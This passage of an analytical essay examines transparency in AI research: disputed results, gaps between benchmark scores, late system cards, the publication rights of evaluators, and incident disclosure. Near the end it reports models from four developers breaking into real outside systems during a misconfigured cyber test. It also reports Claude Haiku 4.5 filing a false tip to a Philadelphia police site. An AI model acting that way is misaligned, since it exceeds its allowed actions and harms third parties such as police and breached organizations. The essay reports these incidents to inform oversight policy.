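The date for breast screening is the date of the critics' preprint, *The importance of transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence research* (Haibe-Kains and colleagues, 2020). The 20 months for AlphaChip end with the San Diego comparison, though Chatterjee's draft leaked about nine months before that.

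Critics can object to missing code as soon as they have read a paper, but they need something to test before they can challenge its results. After getting usable materials, critics took six weeks to challenge the A-Lab's results, four months to challenge GNoME's and about 13 months to challenge AlphaChip's. AlphaChip's results were the hardest to test because the San Diego group first had to rebuild missing parts of the program. Google could have shortened the wait by at least seven months if it had released the code with the paper.

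These delays can make an open team look worse than a secretive one. The A-Lab team published its X-ray data and within six weeks had to defend nearly every compound on its list. Google published too little for anyone to examine its breast-screening results in the same way, so the lack of a similar challenge to its accuracy figures is not evidence that they were right.

Nature's process added to the delays. The journal received the breast-screening objection on February 1, 2020, and published it eight and a half months later. It corrected the A-Lab paper two years after the critics' preprint. Journals need time to check a criticism, and rushing could lead them to publish a bad one, but an editor can attach a brief notice to the disputed paper within days. Nature eventually attached one to the AlphaChip paper.

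### Coverage of the criticism

Nobody seems to have compared the number of news stories about these papers with the number about the criticism. Judging by the stories that are easy to find, the criticism got real attention, but often from more specialized outlets. Broadcasters with huge audiences reported Google's breast-screening result in January 2020. The trade publication Health Imaging covered the critics' objection that October, in *Experts cite Google-led breast cancer screening study*, and MIT Technology Review covered it in November.

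The materials dispute received wider press coverage. 404 Media, Chemistry World, the Financial Times and Silicon Republic all covered it, and Silicon Republic noted that DeepMind had also defended its claims to The Register. In 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had fired a researcher who challenged the AlphaChip result. Coverage of the technical comparison a year later appeared mainly in publications for engineers and programmers.

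A dismissal or a protest letter is easier to report than a disagreement about pre-training, so reporters may notice the conflict but miss the evidence. Critics can improve their chances of coverage by using the same publicity methods as companies. Haibe-Kains's hospital network issued a press release for the objection, which gave reporters a scientist to quote and a reason to write that week. The A-Lab correction of January 2026 had much less to attract reporters, since it came from the original authors and changed the number of successful syntheses from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57.

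Coverage of a dispute can also repeat the disputed claim. News Minimalist (2024), a site that condenses other outlets' stories, ran its summary of the Financial Times article under the headline *DeepMind AI discovers 2 million new materials, sparking controversy*. Someone who read only the headline would have learned that there was a controversy, but not that critics were questioning whether DeepMind had made a discovery at all.

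## Independent tests of what companies claim at launch

When outsiders rerun a public benchmark on a newly released model, their score is sometimes far from the one in the launch announcement. The difference doesn't prove that the company lied, because a benchmark's name doesn't specify every choice involved in running it.

### Why two honest scores can differ

| What can differ | What it means |
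|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions and sample answers that the model sees along with each question |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code or search the web, and how the harness (the software that connects the model to the test) stores its earlier work |
| Computing budget | How long the model may reason before it answers |
| Number of attempts | Whether the model gets one try at each question or several |
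| Model version | Whether the tester used a research prototype, a specially tuned variant or the model that customers get |
| Choice of tests | Which benchmark, which edition of it and which of its questions |

Changing only the number of attempts per problem can nearly double a model's score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a model always solves 10 of them, has a one-in-eight chance of solving each of another 20, and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, it will score 12.5% on average. If it gets eight attempts and one correct answer is enough, it has a 66% chance of solving each of the 20 harder problems, and its average score rises to 23%. The second score is useful to someone who can easily recognize a right answer, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, but it would mislead someone who has to rely on the first answer.

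Access to tools can affect a score as much. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 post about a set of very hard math problems, reports that OpenAI's small model o3-mini solved 20% of them with eight tries and 32% when it could use the programming language Python. Anyone quoting o3-mini's score would have to choose among such figures, all of them accurate.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

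One of the best-known gaps involved the same benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. Mark Chen, its research chief, said on a livestream that no available model solved more than 2% of the problems, but that o3 could solve over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a very large amount of computing power. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, published its own test of the released model on April 18, 2025, in which o3 scored about 10%.

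Two of the choices in the table explain much of the gap. The 25% came from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. OpenAI also said it had tuned the released model for speed, as Gülen (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

Epoch suggested that the difference in problem sets might also have mattered, since OpenAI used an edition with 180 problems and Epoch used a later one with 290. But this can't be the whole explanation if the later edition includes the earlier problems. The released model scored 10% on the 290 problems, which is 29 solutions. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on those.

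OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch found, and Chen mentioned the computing budget when he gave the higher score. Still, readers who remembered only "25%" had the wrong idea of what they would be able to use, and outsiders could not correct it for four months because they had no model to test.

Epoch's ties to OpenAI made the December claim harder to assess. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and commissioned its 300 core problems, and admits that it had not communicated this clearly. The economist Paul Romer objects in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI also had privileged access to problems and solutions. He quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed that OpenAI had not trained o3 on the problems but wrote that "we can’t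 vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete".

The April test weakly supports Glazer's belief, because the released model would probably have scored well above 10% if OpenAI had trained it on the answers. The test is even weaker evidence about the December prototype, which Epoch never got to run. It also shows that an evaluator can accept a company's money and still publish an unflattering result, at least when the evaluator is free to publish.

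### Llama 4 and the private variants

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for one of them, Maverick. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and lets them vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

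The version of Maverick that reached second place on LMArena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which Meta disclosed in small print. Meta released a different version for download, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to TechCrunch. The gap came from testing two different models, not from differences in prompts or computing budgets.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta could also choose among many candidates. In data from two million contests, they identified 27 unreleased Meta models that had competed under false names shortly before the launch. Google had 10 such models between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. LMArena let some companies test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Singh and colleagues argue that most competitors did not know they could do this.

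Picking the best of many scores raises the published score even if the models are all the same. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. In symbols, if a company measures the scores of N variants and publishes the highest, then

E[max(β₁, …, β_N)] > E[β_k],

where β_k is the measured score of one variant and E is the average over many repetitions. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other companies' or labs' models ranked between them.

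The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so a company that entered 27 identical models and published the best result would gain about 20 points on average by chance. That gain amounts to only about three extra wins in every hundred contests, but it would be enough to pass several competitors.

A company's variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring one is real. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. If a company releases the version it finds is better, customers benefit from the testing. The part of the gain due to luck would disappear if LMArena calculated each released model's score only from votes cast after its release. The harm to readers is greater if the company releases a different version from the one that earned the score, as Meta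 did.

The study is less clear about how large the gain would usually be. In a simulation, testing 10 variants added about 100 points, but elsewhere the study puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that users saw its models too rarely. This is a reason to check the analysis, but it doesn't change the result for the two identical copies.

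Testing on the Arena website also gives a company users' questions, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When they trained a model on data that was 70% Arena examples, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A company could therefore earn a higher score honestly, testing only the released model and only once, without making the model much better at anything else.

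"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly recommends that LMArena publish the score of every model variant it tests and let nobody withdraw a score. Much as registration did for drug trials, this would let outsiders count the attempts and discount the best score accordingly.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models independently, published both a high and a low score for GPT-6 Astra. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, gives the results for two harnesses and the cost of each run.

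| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The provider adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between steps, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. With the adapter, Astra did not have to repeat its earlier reasoning, which is probably why the runs cost less. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 24 points with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapter.

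OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% score and calls the benchmark saturated. Constantin (2026), however, is headlined *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That headline is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the harness doesn't solve any games. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, and customers who use Astra with a similar setup can expect the same benefit.

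The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do at its best, while the standard score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, since they all face the same conditions. The choice of score can change which model comes first. In November 2026 a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Another of his posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports a standard-harness score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% would put OpenAI far ahead, although it was nearly nine points behind under equal conditions.

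Some coverage mentioned the difference. The summary at the top of Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% "only with a special test setup". The headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from the Brazilian site TecStudio, mentions both the perfect score and users' complaints about the model. A model can get a perfect score on one set of games and still fail in ordinary use, because the games test only some of the things people ask a model to do.

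ARC Prize must have tested Astra before the public could, since OpenAI's announcement already included the result. Because an independent tester with a fixed method had early access, readers got both numbers almost at once, whereas for o3 they had waited four months. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought early access for commentators worked less well. He found the model impressive, but complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had been allowed to try it in advance.

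These three cases can't show how large the gap between company and outside scores usually is, because they became news for being large or awkward. A fair estimate would need every score in a year's launch announcements and an independent result for each, using the same model version and whatever settings the company disclosed. The benchmarks would also need checking, because matching scores are meaningless if the answer key is wrong. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch reviewed another eight benchmarks and could verify only one, judging three to be flawed and lacking enough information about the other four.

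### Late system cards and the new laws

A system card helps readers most if it appears on the day of the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later.

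On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and each company published a system card the same day. By then a California law required large developers to publish a similar document, though both companies had usually done so before it was required. Two launches are too few to show whether the industry as a whole now publishes these documents sooner.

| Rule | What developers of the most advanced models must do at release | In force |
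|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar report, under the amended version of the law. | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Send the EU's AI Office a report on serious risks before the model goes on the market. Publish a summary if others need it to assess or reduce those risks. | The underlying duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

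The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. SB 53 lets a company use its system card as the transparency report. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outsiders can rarely check how many operations were used to train a model, so a company could still argue that a model like GPT-4.1 falls below the threshold.

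These rules should make missing reports rarer, but they would not have prevented the confusion over o3, Llama 4 or Astra. They deal with severe risks, and none requires a company to list the prompts, attempts and harness behind the scores in its launch announcement, so a company could comply fully and still advertise the best of 27 variants.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Outsiders can respond quickly when a company releases numbers they can analyze. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well the company's models predict text. These are base models, which have finished pretraining (learning to predict the next piece of a text) but not the later training that turns them into assistants.

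The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the piece that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

Two days later, the evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) with Tom Cunningham. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next piece of text had been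 growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by 17%.

Others soon questioned what the bend in the line meant. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then got all the delayed improvements at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described its spring model in much the same way. If so, the recent rate would include a lot of catching up and would not last.

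At METR's earlier rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, and at the new rate it fell by about another 0.12 by mid-November. The average over the four years is about 0.047 a year, only twice the earlier rate. The slopes of the two lines do differ sevenfold, but anyone who expects the faster rate to continue has to assume that the backlog was small.

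The measurement could also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. That change can't easily explain a bend in the curve in 2026, though, since it came two years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that the set of code was small.

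Pachocki's aim was to propose that AI companies set common limits based partly on loss. Critics replied that a model can keep improving through later training even if its loss stays the same. By November 30, Vladimir Ivanov had tested this on models with downloadable weights. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among models with equal loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

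On December 4, twelve days after OpenAI published its data, Anthropic released its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but listed three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit. OpenAI had worried that publishing would show its competitors more clearly where it stood, but Anthropic's release gave OpenAI similar information about Anthropic.

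All this happened without peer review, and it gave the public a better account of the data than OpenAI's post alone. Raschka (2026), who responded the same day in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised the "rare transparency". But outsiders could only reinterpret the numbers, not measure the loss again, because they had neither the base models nor the code that OpenAI tested them on. Even this much openness is unusual. METR saw far more detailed evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

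### DeepMind's two accounts of its research speed

Claims about how fast a company's own research is moving are even harder to check. In October 2026, for example, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

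On November 29 the Financial Times published an interview with DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains and credited it with a faster launch schedule. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) lists four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18, and adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

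Both accounts could be true. If each advance now takes 50% more work than before and AI does a third of the lab's work, AI will be a major factor in every result, but the lab will progress no faster than it used to. Four launches in five weeks don't prove faster research either, because the models belong to one family and differ mainly in their balance of speed and depth.

The two accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. The October report attributed its unusually high score to computing power and organization, while Kavukcuoglu, in the interview, credited self-improvement for the gains of a family that includes Argon. DeepMind may have learned something in the weeks between, or Kavukcuoglu may have described the same facts more enthusiastically.

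The October account deserves more weight because it defined what it was measuring, gave figures and made a less exciting claim than DeepMind could have made. But DeepMind may have had a reason to be modest, since reports of self-improving AI could alarm regulators. An outsider would need the dated scores behind the index to choose between the two accounts with any confidence. METR had that kind of data from OpenAI's record and needed only two days to analyze it.

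## Who decides when outside findings and incidents are disclosed

OpenAI chose to publish the loss figures that METR analyzed. Evaluators who need unpublished data must get the company's permission, and the company can set conditions. The most important condition is who holds publication rights, the contractual power to decide whether, when and in what form findings become public. Drug companies have negotiated these rights with university doctors for decades, and researchers have studied the terms.

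### Publication rights in drug trials

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing products and found that all four worked equally well. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study, and the contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. JAMA accepted the paper, but Dong withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, and it did not come out until 1997.

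In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty protocols put some constraint on publication. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. In 16 trials the company could see results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

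A later and much larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* by Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues (2016), examined 647 trial protocols that six ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let the company reject manuscripts or at least review them first. A company that can only review a paper may delay it by a month or two, perhaps to apply for a patent, but can't stop it. Of the articles from published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 74% did not mention the agreement.

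Neither study shows how often companies used these powers. A company might hold a veto for years and never block a paper. But authors who know about the veto may soften a paper before submitting it for approval, and the protocols would not show those changes.

Universities can refuse to let a sponsor control publication. In a survey of administrators at 107 American medical schools, published in 2005, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that more than 85% would reject a clause letting the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, but 41% would accept one that stopped researchers from sharing data with others after the trial. Such a clause would let researchers publish their conclusions while preventing outsiders from checking them against the data.

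Journal editors also tried to limit the companies' control. In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would refuse studies if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Journals might also require authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and took responsibility for the analysis. Gøtzsche and his colleagues also found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004, so the rule does not seem to have changed the contracts quickly.

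In 2005, JAMA began requiring an academic statistician to independently analyze the data from any trial that a company's own statisticians had analyzed. Elizabeth Wager and colleagues later found that JAMA published fewer industry-funded studies after the change, which suggests that some companies took their trials to other journals. JAMA dropped the requirement in 2013. An AI company can avoid an editor's conditions even more easily by publishing on its own website.

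### The 2026 negotiations over evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

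The companies said they were concerned about trade secrets. Under embedded evaluation, an outside team works inside the company with access to its internal systems, and its members could later take what they learned to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the teams work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Watching the evaluators could discourage employees from speaking frankly to them. Keeping evaluators at one company would make it harder to compare companies or notice a fault that several of them share. Neither measure settles what goes into the report. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that arguments over redactions arise because the information companies want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

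Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

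Anthropic's reply partly confirms the account of the unnamed sources, though sources in a negotiation may have their own reasons for talking. A right to approve a new firm's reports is a form of editorial control, even if temporary. It also applies to the evaluators least able to object, since a new firm has no reputation yet and may need the contract.

Payment can also give a company influence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the agreement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Sponsorship bias in the drug trials showed why funding matters, though the bias seemed to depend more on the funder's control over the study than on the money alone.

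### What METR may publish

On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, without revealing the removed content.

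These are much better terms than METR once had. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had left out of its public evaluation of GPT-5 and said the omissions had not affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a METR post about the report, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in it but had no editorial control.

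| METR's work | Power over publication | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to disclose findings outside the companies | Not applicable |
| GPT-5 | METR left out some details and excerpts | None on the conclusions |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Each company approved the non-public evidence from its own systems | No important evidence missing, except where the report says so |
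| Anthropic's research speed, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |

METR gained more freedom to publish over this period, but readers of its latest assessment could see less of the important evidence. The subject probably explains much of the change, because an account of how fast a company's research is moving, and why, contains details competitors would want. The right to redact any non-public information is also broader than the "narrow" categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, so the assessment may have had separate terms.

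METR has used its freedom to criticize Anthropic. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had since appeared. It published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

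The assessment published in November also showed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in its private risk report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was technically consistent with that number, but most readers would not have guessed that the number was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

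Readers still have to take most of this on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Two careful reviewers might therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December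 11.

Byrne is right that the two decisions are separate. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors may be sincere, since it has called for slower AI development, but the redactions also protect its lead. Letting a few more people see the evidence in confidence would reduce the need to trust either Anthropic or METR. A second evaluator could also read the evidence under the same restrictions and write its own assessment. If the two assessments disagreed, the public would at least know that the conclusion depended on the evaluator.

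### Why private access may not be enough

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in September that the debate over auditing should have started with getting AI companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that auditors need a precise claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are usually too vague to audit, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk.

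Suppose a company says its monitoring is adequate. An auditor could examine the system and agree, but readers would not know what either meant by "adequate". If the company published how many harmful actions it had planted in a test and how many the monitor had caught, other researchers could argue about whether the test was realistic and what catch rate would be good enough. An auditor could then check the numbers.

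Cotra gives three reasons to publish. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so papers and system cards are the main way they learn about each other's safety methods. Scientists outside the industry can contribute only if they know what the companies know, and they gain less than employees do from moving fast. Publication also lets readers judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

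She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts or code from one of its own investigations. She thinks outsiders may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should have to rely on its scientific judgment as little as possible. The November assessment fell well short of that standard. Her first reason also conflicts with Anthropic's case for redaction, because a detail that helps a competitor make its models safer may also help it make them more capable. The conflict is probably smaller for evidence about monitoring failures or harmful behavior than about training methods.

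### One testing fault, four announcements

Disclosure can also mislead even when every company tells the truth about its own part of an event. In May 2026, during cybersecurity tests run with the company Irregular, models from four developers broke into real systems outside the test. Irregular told the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the public learned about the incidents through four separate announcements over seven weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs first, and Google confirmed its case on September 18.

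OpenAI attributed its incidents to a misconfigured test. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test systems had live internet access, but the models had been told they were in a simulation. After Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue.

Four failures at four companies look like much stronger evidence of a widespread problem than one failure at a shared supplier. Suppose each company had a 5% chance of such an incident in a given month. If these risks were independent, the chance of all four having one in the same month would be 1 in 160,000, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the real risk was far higher than 5%. But a single faulty setup with a 5% chance of occurring could explain all four incidents.

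This could happen without the companies coordinating a misleading story. Each could describe its own incident accurately and leave out competitors' incidents, which it may not have known about or been free to discuss. Irregular knew the incidents were connected. Reporters could also find the link by comparing the announcements, as The Next Web had done for the first three companies in August. But Constantin writes that most coverage had presented the cases as separate breakouts by different models.

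The incidents were not harmless, even though they shared a cause. Real organizations had intruders in their systems, and models from four developers all failed to stop when the test reached those organizations. This is some evidence of how current models behave when told that nothing is real, but much weaker evidence of how often they break out of a properly isolated test.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

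In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Anthropic made the incident public on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered several cases on real websites. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

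The tip ended up marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. But the company could not have known in July the tip would be harmless, because it did not yet know the tip existed. A detective who believed it might have spent those two months on a false lead.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have reported this case sooner. The police had the tip but no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic had records that could link the tip to the model, so the timing of disclosure depended on how often it searched those records and what it did after finding something.

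Publishing several incidents together, as Anthropic did, helps readers see a pattern they might miss in scattered announcements. It can also tempt a company to delay disclosure until its review is complete, but the people affected don't need the full review. A company can tell a police department about a false tip the same day it finds one and publish the wider account later.

### Fixed deadlines in computer security

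Security researchers have long argued over when to publish a flaw in someone else's software. If they publish at once, criminals may exploit the flaw before the vendor can fix it, but if they wait for the vendor's permission, the vendor may never fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the vendor a set time to act.

Project Zero, a security team at Google, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team usually waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details.

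Some evidence suggests that the threat of publication leads vendors to fix flaws faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. Better engineering may explain part of that drop.

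A 90-day deadline would not have hurried anyone in the Irregular case, because a deadline counted from late July would have expired in late October, more than a month after Google's announcement. A common publication date would have helped more. After researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in processors from several manufacturers, the companies agreed to disclose them together in January 2018. The companies had known about the flaws for about seven months, and news leaked a few days early, but the public heard from the start that the whole industry was affected.

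AI companies could often accept shorter disclosure deadlines than software vendors. Security researchers delay publication mainly because millions of people may still be running the flawed software. Once Irregular had cut off the faulty test's internet access, a brief public statement that one supplier's error had affected four companies would have given attackers little help. More time is reasonable if a report describes a weakness in a model that people are still using, especially since retraining may not fix it within 90 days.

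In security, a disclosure deadline usually starts when an outsider reports the flaw. Nobody reported the Philadelphia tip to Anthropic, so such a deadline would have started only when the company found the tip itself. Deadlines in AI incident laws also depend on the company discovering the incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law defines such incidents so narrowly that a false tip marked as spam would almost certainly not count, and the reports go to a state office rather than to the public.

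A contract between a developer and a testing firm could also require the firm to tell every affected developer and outside organization within days of finding an incident. It could allow the firm to publish a short notice a week later saying how many companies were involved. A fuller account, with redactions marked, could follow on a date fixed in the contract, even if some developers were not ready to announce their part.

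## Racing to announce mathematical results, 2025 to 2026

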